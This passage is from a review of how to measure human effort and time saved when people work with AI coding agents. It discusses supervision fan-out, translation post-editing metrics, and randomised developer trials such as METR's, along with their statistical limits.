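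Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%, depending on the decision support. The 36% cut came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. With three people per version, the exact percentages are uncertain, but automation clearly didn't eliminate the delays caused by operators not noticing problems.

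Long and colleagues built a dashboard to deal with this problem among others. In their test, each developer had 20 minutes for six small programming jobs, once with the dashboard and its planning and logging tools and once without. Their average rating for how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them was 6.2 out of 7 with the dashboard, compared with 3.6 without it. With the dashboard, they also ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, up from 2.31, and rated the effort of keeping track of the agents at 2.8, down from 4.6. They didn't feel significantly more in control or better at redirecting an agent.

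The tasks didn't include reviewing or merging code, so these figures probably overstate how many agents a developer can supervise in ordinary work. In the example with a fan-out of 5, adding 5 minutes of review to each interaction would reduce the fan-out to 3, even if no agent ever had to wait.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) checked whether such formulas predict what people can do. Twelve people guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze to fetch objects, and had eight minutes before the maze blew up. They collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but with six or eight they also left more robots behind. The best number was between four and six.

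The simple formula's predictions varied with the team size used for the measurements. People with only two robots had time to keep changing their routes, which shortened the neglect times, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Adding waiting time made the predictions more consistent, but too low. A developer with a single agent may likewise interrupt it more than it needs, so researchers can't assume that neglect time measured with one agent will hold for six.

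Another method, from *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004), is to count the average number of active robots. When Crandall and Cummings tried it, the estimate rose with the number of robots available, because the count includes active robots whether or not they are doing anything useful. Counting how many coding agents someone has running has the same problem.

Fan-out also measures capacity, which can change while the effort a task takes stays the same. Olsen and Goodrich observe that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. If the coding agent took 40 minutes instead of 20 to do the same work, the fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but the developer would still spend 5 minutes on each interaction. A task that needs four interactions would take 20 minutes of the developer's time in either case. Waiting time lowers the fan-out without necessarily adding to the developer's effort.

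What these studies contribute to a count of human effort is mainly interaction time, and Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, regaining the context, planning and giving the instruction. They expected regaining the context to be the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Because much of this happens in the operator's head, they suggested working backwards from the fan-out people actually achieve:

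interaction time = neglect time / (fan-out − 1)

If a developer can keep only three of the 20-minute agents busy, the formula gives 10 minutes per interaction, even if a screen recording shows 5. The developer could have spent the other 5 minutes thinking, or agents could have been waiting unnoticed, and the formula can't separate the two.

### Time, edits and thought in correcting translations

Translators were correcting machine output, which they call post-editing, long before developers were. In *Repairing Texts* (2001), the translation scholar Hans Krings divided the effort of post-editing into three parts. Temporal effort is the time the correction takes, technical effort is the typing, deleting and moving of text, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find a fault and decide how to fix it. The division also applies easily to code, as these invented cases show.

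| Correction | Time | Edits | Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function throughout the program | 1 min | 200 lines | Little |
| Find and fix one wrong comparison sign | 45 min | 1 character | A lot |
| Establish that a change is correct as it stands | 20 min | None | A lot |

Edits are the easiest of the three to count. Snover and colleagues (2006) proposed a measure called HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. A person corrects a machine translation with as few changes as possible, until it is fluent and has the right meaning. Then:

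HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected version

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a whole phrase. Suppose a system translates a shop's rule as "The payment must be refunded after 30 days", when the original says it must not be. Adding "not" is one edit, and the corrected sentence has nine words, so the HTER is only 11%. But the translator can find the error only by comparing the sentence with the original, and missing it would reverse the shop's policy. A clumsy sentence with four misplaced words would have a much higher HTER, yet might take only seconds to fix.

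HTER also compares only the first and last versions. If a translator rewrites a sentence three times and then restores the original wording, the score is zero. For coding agents, the equivalent would be counting the lines that differ between an agent's proposed change and the version people finally accept. This count is a useful sign of how much of the output survived, but it omits all the effort of checking the lines that nobody changed.

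Translation researchers have studied people's thinking by asking them to think aloud and by recording keystrokes to look for pauses. A long pause before a correction often reflects a hard decision, but the person may also have been interrupted, for example by a phone call. Thinking aloud gives more detail but can slow people down.

### Scoring a conversation by its quality and cost

Chat systems and coding agents already record every message, so a measure based on those logs needs no questionnaires or eye trackers. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues introduced a well-known early example, PARADISE, for systems that people talk to, such as a telephone service for train times. It scores a conversation by how well it achieved the task, minus penalties for factors such as the number of turns and of misunderstandings that someone had to repair. The researchers weighted each penalty by fitting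 the formula to users' satisfaction ratings, so a factor that doesn't affect satisfaction gets little weight, even if it takes up a lot of time.

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, adapted the idea to work with language models but did not use satisfaction to set the weights. Their score for a session is:

productivity = *z*(quality) − *z*(cost)

Here *z* means the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same task. A language model graded the quality of the finished work from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two of the researchers. Cost comes from the length of the conversation in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, each about three-quarters of an English word:

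cost = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

User tokens stand for the effort of writing, and agent tokens stand for the effort of reading. Agent tokens get half the weight because people read faster than they write.

Most of the data came from Collaborative Gym, a collection of sessions in which people worked with agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. It had 112 sessions of travel planning, 69 of analysing tables and 47 of writing the related-work section of a research paper. The main analysis used the 184 sessions that ended with a finished product. Imai and colleagues added 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large dataset and chart the result.

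Sessions with equally good results varied widely in the number of weighted tokens they took. Among the travel plans in the top quality group, the number ranged from 854 to 60,324, about 70 times as many. Users' ratings mostly did not reflect such differences. When quality was equal, satisfaction was lower after sessions that took more weighted tokens, but students' confidence in their charts was higher.

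Longer conversations had better results in some tasks and worse results in others. Imai and colleagues measured this with a correlation that runs from −1, when the longest conversations have the worst results, to +1, when they have the best.

| Task | Correlation between cost and quality |
|---|---|
| Reviewing earlier research | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
| Analysing tables | −0.13 |
| Making a chart from data | −0.48 |

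Treating shorter conversations as always better would therefore penalise useful discussion in the research reviews. But the correlations don't establish that longer conversations improved the reviews or worsened the charts. A student struggling with the analysis would probably have had both a longer conversation and a worse chart.

Imai and colleagues also compared the most and least productive quarters of the sessions. In the most productive, 44% of the agent's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27% in the least productive, and users had to repair misunderstandings less often. The researchers conclude that agents should ask their questions early. But both groups averaged 1.81 probing questions per session, so part of the difference in percentages arises because the productive sessions were shorter, which is partly why they scored as productive under the formula. An experiment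 that told some agents to ask early and others not to would test this conclusion.

The formula can also rank a poor result above an excellent one. Suppose the average session for a task has a quality of 3.5 and a cost of 10,000, with standard deviations of 1 and 8,000. An excellent result (5) at a cost of 30,000 scores 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. A poor result (2) at a cost of 2,000 scores −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so it ranks higher, even though someone may have to redo the work. The scores also average zero within each task, so they can't show whether people would have been faster without AI.

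### Are tokens a good stand-in for effort?

Tokens are easy to count, and the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Token counts work best for ordinary chat, in which people write most of what they contribute and read most of what comes back. With agents, they are a weaker measure of how much people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. One minute of output would take six to nine minutes to read, and developers often skim or ignore it.

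The travel session with the most weighted tokens had 60,324. If nearly all of them came from the agent, the user faced about 120,000 tokens of text, which would take more than six hours to read at the same speed. The user is unlikely to have read all of that to plan a trip. The session was probably much more work than the one with the fewest weighted tokens, but not necessarily 70 times as much.

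The weight of 0.5 is also a rough guess. For someone who reads 238 words a minute (the average behind that reading speed) and composes 40, the weight would have to be about 0.17 for tokens to reflect time. Imai and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 2, and also counted user tokens alone, agent tokens alone and the number of turns. The resulting rankings of sessions correlated at 0.70 or more for Collaborative Gym and 0.91 or more for the charts. Their broad findings therefore don't depend on the exact weight, but a correlation of 0.70 allows many sessions to change rank.

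A more serious problem is that checking an agent's work produces few tokens. An agent can report in one sentence that it has fixed the discount-code bug, and the developer may then spend 20 minutes testing the fix without typing a word. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens don't measure attention, frustration or the effort of judging whether an answer is correct. This makes tokens a poor basis for comparing autonomous and mixed-initiative systems. If only messages are counted, the autonomous system seems to require almost no human effort, because most of that effort comes after the conversation. Counting everything the agent wrote while it worked makes the effort seem very large, although the user may have read none of it.

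Time stamps on each message would help, since they show how long the user took to respond. Researchers then need a rule for how long a gap between messages counts as a break, as METR did when it estimated active time from coding transcripts. No such rule can count the 20 minutes of testing if the developer doesn't return to the conversation afterwards.

### Agent actions per human prompt

A simpler measure from logs is the number of actions an agent takes for each prompt from a person. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports this figure for a team that used AI agents to develop the Atria Dawn model. For each of 22 team members, the researchers divided the total agent actions over the previous seven days by the total prompts that person wrote. The median rose from 11.0 on 7 August 2026 to 28.5 on 4 September.

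The rise in actions per prompt in the team's logs doesn't show that people's effort per unit of work fell by more than half, because neither prompts nor actions have a fixed size. Suppose a developer gets a job done with 10 prompts of 3 minutes each, the agent takes 110 actions, and the review takes 15 minutes. A month later the developer does a similar job with 4 carefully written prompts of 10 minutes each. The agent takes 114 actions, and because it did more between prompts, the review takes 30 minutes. Actions per prompt have risen from 11.0 to 28.5, as in the team's logs, but human time has also risen, from 45 minutes to 70.

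The ratio also rises when an agent wastes actions, for instance by repeatedly running the same failing test. It would rise too if the team switched to work that needs many small steps, such as monitoring long training runs. Because the ratio measures neither the value of the result nor the time the work would have taken by hand, it can't show how much effort the agents saved.

The Atria Dawn team warns against reading the rise as growing autonomy, and argues that each human judgement now leads to more agent actions. Its other records support the warning. People recalled a difficulty in 588 tasks, and human intervention got the work moving again in 76% of them, most often by adding context, diagnosing the problem or changing the method.

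## What have randomised trials with software developers found, and why do they disagree?

A randomised trial can estimate how long people would have taken on average without AI, which message logs can't show. In trials with software developers, the estimated effect of AI has ranged from 56% less time per task to 19% more. The trials differed in their tools, their tasks, how well the developers knew the code, and what counted as finished work.

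### Trials of early coding assistants

The trial with the largest saving used a very small task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked each to write a simple web server that only had to turn a text request into the right text reply, without handling real network traffic. They randomly gave 45 of the programmers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as people typed. The task counted as done when the program passed twelve automated tests, which the programmers could see.

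Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). The clock ran from the moment someone opened the assignment until their code passed every test, so it measured elapsed time, including any breaks. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

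The programmers earned less the longer they took, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. This gave them a strong reason to hurry and little reason to write maintainable code, and Peng and colleagues did not assess the code's quality. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which make Copilot. *Dear Diary* (2024) cites a similar experiment at the bank ANZ, where programmers with Copilot were 42% more productive on set tasks.

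*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial that used a more realistic task. The researchers asked 96 Google engineers to add a logging service to ten files of code they hadn't seen before. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to fit the surrounding code, and wrote code from a request in plain English. The researchers counted time spent in the editor and related tools, which is closer to active human time than Peng's measure.

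The engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated a saving of 21%. This is more than the 16% gap between the averages, partly because the researchers compared the logarithms of the times, which gives very long sessions less weight. The interval runs from a 40% saving to a 3% increase, so the data don't quite rule out that the tools made no difference.

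Three companies instead randomised their developers' access to Copilot for everyday work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), but the companies had designed and run the trials, according to MIT Sloan. Microsoft enrolled 1,746 developers from September 2022, and Accenture enrolled 320 from July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave all of its 3,054 developers access within two months, in random order.

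Across the 4,867 developers in the combined analysis, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied between the three trials.

Many developers with access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing users with non-users would have brought back the selection effects that randomisation removes, so Cui and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups and attributed the difference to the people who used the tool. If half of a group uses Copilot and the whole group completes 10% more work than the control group, the method estimates that Copilot raised its users' output by 20%. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also magnifies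 any part of the difference that is due to chance.

Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI tools and wanted access. The same problem later affected a trial by the nonprofit METR much more severely.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how long 16 open-source developers spent on real work in code they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

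Each developer listed bugs, new features and other tasks they wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. This order kept developers from listing easier tasks for one side of the comparison. Developers could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

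METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers reported their working time on each task, including time spent on changes after another developer's review. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and still believed afterwards that it had.

The 19% comes from a formula that adjusts for the difficulty of each task:

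log(time) = *a* + *b* × (1 if the task allowed AI, 0 if not) + *c* × log(predicted time without AI) + chance variation

The researchers fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to the data. The percentage change due to AI is *e*^*b* − 1, so a *b* of about 0.17 means 19% more time. The adjustment matters because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had predicted those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing the raw averages instead would have given a 34% slowdown.

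To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours that passed their checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. In a job that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this would mean about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. The time saved on coding and searching was less than the time added by the other activities.

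Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and often spent time reading, testing or editing a change before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and solved it by hand.

Becker and colleagues checked whether flaws in the design could have produced the slowdown. For tasks that had recordings, self-reported times gave a 24% slowdown and the length of the recordings gave 25%. A few developers had left tasks unfinished, but those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. The slowdown could still be very small, because its confidence interval starts at 2%. The interval was somewhat wider when the calculation also allowed for chance variation in which developers took part, so the evidence that AI slowed them down at all is not overwhelming.

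### METR's late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than the first trial's. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers by then.

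METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but the trial had several problems, and METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

| Problem | Probable effect on the estimated saving |
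|---|---|
| Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. | Too small, since the people who expected the most from AI stayed away. |
| Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. | Too small, since AI probably helps more than average with those tasks. |
| METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. | Probably too small, since keen users of AI had less reason to put up with working without it. |
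| Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of them. | Probably too small, if they gave up on the tasks that take longest by hand. |
| Developers worked on other things while agents ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. | Unclear. Too small if they counted the agent's running time as their own, too large if they forgot the minutes spent checking on it. |
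| The finished work sometimes differed in quality, tests or documentation. | Unclear. Too small if the AI versions were better, too large if they were worse. |

Withholding tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has twelve tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time needed by 5% on eight of them and by 50% on the other four, an average saving of 20%. If the developer withholds those four, the trial will show a saving of only 5%, however carefully the researchers randomise the rest. One participant admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

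Withheld tasks matter only if developers can tell where AI will help. In METR's first trial, developers were far too optimistic overall but had some idea of which tasks suited AI. On tasks where they predicted it would save at least a third of their time, AI didn't slow them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the second trial. AI reduced the time taken by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

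TFD then made a rough adjustment for the missing data, which raised the saving from 6%, the figure for the whole sample, to 20%. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it did in the cases with the largest savings in the data. These assumptions deliberately favour a large saving. For example, METR's survey measured the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. The 20% is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as an estimate of what AI saved. But calculations from the trial's tasks can't rule out much larger savings on tasks that never entered it.

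### Other recent trials

Several newer experiments measured something other than developers' time on their usual work. Borg (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. Its 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, each took part in one of two phases. In the first, they added a feature to a web application, and those with AI took about 31% less time at the median. In the second, a randomised trial, new participants extended the resulting code without AI. How long they took didn't depend significantly on whether the original developer had used AI. This is some evidence that later correction work doesn't simply cancel out the initial time savings, although a study of one small application can't show what happens over years of maintenance.

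Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI didn't finish significantly sooner, and they scored lower on a test of their understanding of the material. People who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it do the work, but they chose their own approach, so they may have been more interested in learning. If weaker understanding makes later repairs slower, a trial that stops timing when the code runs misses part of the human effort.

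Agents can also fail badly on specialised work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of tests with a few engineers at a company. They finished 14 of 21 tasks without AI and only 4 of 21 with an agent. On the second day, the engineer with the most AI experience finished the only task completed with the agent, and the most experienced robotics engineer finished none with it. With so few people, differences in skill and in the choice of tasks could have strongly affected the results.

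Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger and longer trial of current agents, with social scientists rather than developers. Researchers randomly gave 400 people two months of access to Claude Code. After six months, those people had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. In the control group, 35% also used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those with free access, so the trial measured the effect of offering a tool much more than the effect of using one. It also left out keen users, as METR's second trial partly did, because it recruited only people who had not yet adopted coding agents.

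### Putting the results on one scale

Some trials measured minutes per task and others counted finished tasks. If people work the same number of hours and the tasks stay the same size, a simple formula converts one into the other:

change in time per task = 1 / (1 + change in number of tasks) − 1

Suppose a developer completes 10 tasks in 40 hours, or one every 4 hours. With 26% more output, the developer completes 12.6 tasks in that time, or one every 3.2 hours, which is 21% less time per task. Conversely, Peng's 56% time saving means a programmer could do 126% more such jobs in the same time. People often call this result "56% faster", which understates it if "faster" refers to speed.

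| Developers | AI tools | Work | Change in time per task | 95% interval | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 freelancers, 2022 | Copilot | One small set task | −56% | −89% to −21% | 2.3 |
| 4,867 in three companies, 2022–23 | Copilot | Everyday work | −21% | −32% to −6% | 1.3 |
| 96 at Google, 2024 | Google's own | One set task in unfamiliar code | −21% | −40% to +3% | 1.3 |
| 16 in open source, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor | Their own tasks | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.8 |
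| 10 of those 16, late 2025 | Any, including newer agents | Their own tasks | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2 |
| 47 others in open source, late 2025 | Any, including newer agents | Their own tasks | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.0 |

The converted figure for the three companies is the least certain in the table, because nobody there recorded how long each task took. If developers worked 44 hours instead of 40 because they enjoyed coding more with Copilot, the time per task would have fallen by only 13%. If they kept to 40 hours but each pull request contained 10% less work, the saving would be about 12%. They could also have saved more than 21% and spent some of the saved time on meetings or design work, which wouldn't appear in a count of pull requests.

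The factors also cover only the time each trial recorded. None of the trials in the table included the time colleagues spent reviewing the code, so none measured total human effort.

### Which explanations hold up?

Chance could account for part of the spread. Peng's interval overlaps with those from Google and the three companies, so savings of 56% and 21% don't clearly conflict. Chance is a less likely explanation for METR's first result, because a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that if AI had the same true effect in that trial and in Google's, results so far apart would occur only about 1% of the time.

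*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. It estimated that 99% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. To put time and output on the same scale, it divided each difference between working with and without AI by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. AI's benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not clearly different from zero.

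The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies, and no other feature that Maier and colleagues tested had a statistically significant effect. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and self-contained, and they rarely require knowledge of a large program or approval from a demanding colleague. Any of these differences could explain the effect of setting, and fourteen studies are too few to separate them. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller benefits, 0.08 compared with 0.50, although that gap could be due to chance.

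**The outcome measured.** The choice of outcome can change the answer within a single trial. In the three companies, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests, but they saved changes to their code only 14% more often and compiled it 38% more often. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures related to productivity in the research on coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. Counts of output can also rise without more work getting done, for example when AI writes longer code for the same purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that gains in coding don't fully carry over into finished software. But the Peng, Google and METR trials all measured time and got different answers, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain the disagreement.

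The trials also differed in the quality of work they required. In Peng's and Google's trials, a task was complete once the code passed automated tests. METR's developers also had to satisfy the people who maintain their projects, who expect documentation, thorough tests and a consistent style. Becker and colleagues report that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of such a task right by themselves but missed some of these requirements. The same output might have passed as finished in Peng's trial and needed another half-hour of work in METR's. This probably explains part of the gap, but developers in the three companies also had to get their code through review and still completed more of it with AI. A trial could test this explanation by randomly varying the standard the work has to meet, but none of these trials did so.

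**Familiarity with the code.** Someone who has worked on a program for five years may fix a bug sooner than they can explain it to an AI. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. One developer, using a particular tool for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Developers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

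Familiarity with the code could explain why METR's and Google's results differ, since the code in Google's trial was new to everyone, but other evidence is mixed. Developers in the three companies were doing their everyday work, presumably often in code they knew, and they completed more of it with Copilot. The developers in Anthropic's trial were using a library that was new to them, yet AI didn't make them significantly faster. The ten who returned for METR's second trial were at least as familiar with their projects as before. If their 18% saving is real, familiarity alone does not prevent AI from saving time.

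The trials also gave mixed results on how general experience affects the gains. Less experienced developers seemed to gain more in Peng's trial and at the three companies. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but chance could easily have produced that difference.

Researchers who set a task may pick one that suits AI, even unintentionally. Becker and colleagues suspect that Peng's task, a simple web server, resembles many examples in the models' training data. METR avoided this problem by letting developers choose their tasks, but asked them to split long jobs into pieces of at most two hours. That excluded the long jobs on which an agent might save or waste the most effort. By the second trial, developers were withholding the tasks that suited AI best. Task choice therefore probably makes Peng's estimate too high for ordinary work and METR's second estimate too low.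 It is a weaker explanation for the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial, which took place before most developers objected to working without AI. METR has since considered returning to set tasks, which would stop developers from withholding any, but researchers might again pick tasks that suit AI.

Improvements in the tools can't explain why some trials found larger savings than others, since the trials of the oldest assistants in the table found some of the largest savings. Maier and colleagues likewise found that the average benefit stayed about the same as they added newer studies. But their running average still included the old studies and stopped in 2025, so it would have been slow to show any improvement.

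METR's two trials are a better test because their designs were nearly the same. AI made tasks take 19% longer in the first trial and 18% less time for returning developers in the second. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals suggests that a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty if nothing had changed. The selection problems probably made the second estimate of time saved too small, which strengthens the case that something improved. Better models may not be the only cause, because the developers had also had more practice. In the first trial, the one developer who had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor did save time. A second developer later reported having had more than 100 hours of experience, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated saving from about 25% to roughly zero.

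METR published the second trial's results in February 2026, so they don't cover the stronger agents released since. They also can't show whether autonomous or mixed-initiative work took less human effort, because METR randomised whether developers could use AI but let them choose how to use it. Of the developer trials described so far, only the small comparison of Copilot and OpenHands by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues randomised the order in which people used two kinds of AI system.

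## How can we know how long the work would have taken without AI?

The time AI saves on a task depends on the counterfactual time, which is how long the same work would have taken without AI and which nobody observes. A developer who has fixed the discount-code bug with an agent can't then redo the fix by hand for a fair comparison, because they already know the cause. Randomised trials get around this by timing similar people or similar tasks without AI, but they need people who are still willing to work that way, and one participant in METR's second trial compared doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

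Higher pay or shorter, more intensive trials might bring some of these people back. METR also considered having each developer do either all of their tasks with AI or all of them without it. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would have even more reason to stay away. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how long the work takes without AI. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate that time from records of work that people did with AI.

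### METR's transcript study

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR published a study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced the month before. Deng estimated how long the work would have taken without AI and how long each person had spent on it, then calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day.

Deng estimated the time people spent from the messages they typed, dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting every window that contained at least one human message. Suppose a developer writes to an agent at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31. Those messages fall into two windows, so the developer's active time is 20 minutes. If they also write to a second agent at 10:05, the total is still 20 minutes, because overlapping sessions count only once. The estimate is rough, since a one-word approval can add 10 minutes, while half an hour of reading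 code without typing adds nothing.

Deng used two language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but left the code changes in full. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. Deng told it to exclude time for failed or abandoned requests, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Any time the person spent on these in Claude Code still counts, so it lowers the factor. If GPT-5 estimates 12 hours for the day's successful work and the person was active in 18 windows, or 3 hours, the factor is 4.

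To check GPT-5's estimates, Deng compared 34 of them with estimates by METR staff. Four people estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated another 8 from the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses. But nobody had timed the work without AI, so both sets of estimates could be wrong even where they agree.

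The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for variation between days.

### Why these factors are probably too high

Deng calls the factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made the staff. In most of the 34 comparisons, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the human one. GPT-5 tended to treat a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and because it read each transcript separately, it could credit work that the user undid in a later session. The staff were often specialists in their tasks and would have needed less time than the general "experienced engineer" in GPT-5's instructions. When Deng asked several of them at the end of a day how many times faster Claude Code had made their work, every answer was below the calculated factor.

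The factors also cover only the tasks people chose to do with Claude Code, which tend to be those where they expect it to help. The bound is soft because someone could save even more time with AI tools the study didn't cover, though Deng thought this unlikely for these seven.

The person with the highest factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the other six people. Factors were also higher on days when people ran more agents in parallel. This is partly a result of the method, which counts a 10-minute window once even if the person writes to two agents in it, but counts the output of both agents in full. If both outputs are useful, the person did get more done in those 10 minutes.

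This person wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so an agent could sometimes run for one to three hours or more while they started other sessions. They were active in Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day. At a factor of 11.6, each day's work would have taken roughly 130 hours by hand, or more than three ordinary working weeks. Nobody would have spent three weeks on those tasks, so the factor can't measure the time this person saved.

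In this person's most extreme transcript, the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand. The person typed two messages, and the factor was 196, which implies about 4 minutes of human time. Reading the evaluation with any care would probably have taken longer, but reading time counts only if the person types something along the way.

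With only seven people, Deng couldn't tell whether running agents in parallel caused the higher factors. The person who did this most may also have been more skilled or had more suitable tasks. But METR's trials randomised one task at a time, so they may have missed savings from working on several at once.

### Estimates from chats and finished code

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers far more people in much less detail. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by 80%, a time savings factor of 5. In one extreme case, it estimated that people developed school curricula in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

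Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't account for work outside the chat, such as checking Claude's answers or turning them into a finished product. Claude's instructions mentioned time spent carrying out suggestions elsewhere, but Claude could only guess how long that took. In GDPval, reviewing the output of a 404-minute task took 109 minutes. At the same rate, reviewing the output of a 90-minute task would take 24 minutes. Adding this to the 18 minutes in the chat would reduce the factor from 5 to about 2.1.

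Anthropic's first estimate, that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, also made no allowance for failure. In a January 2026 update, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks whose prompts required a college education to understand, again by Claude's own judgement. Allowing for failures cut the estimate to 1.2 points based on chats and 1.0 based on use through Anthropic's programming interface.

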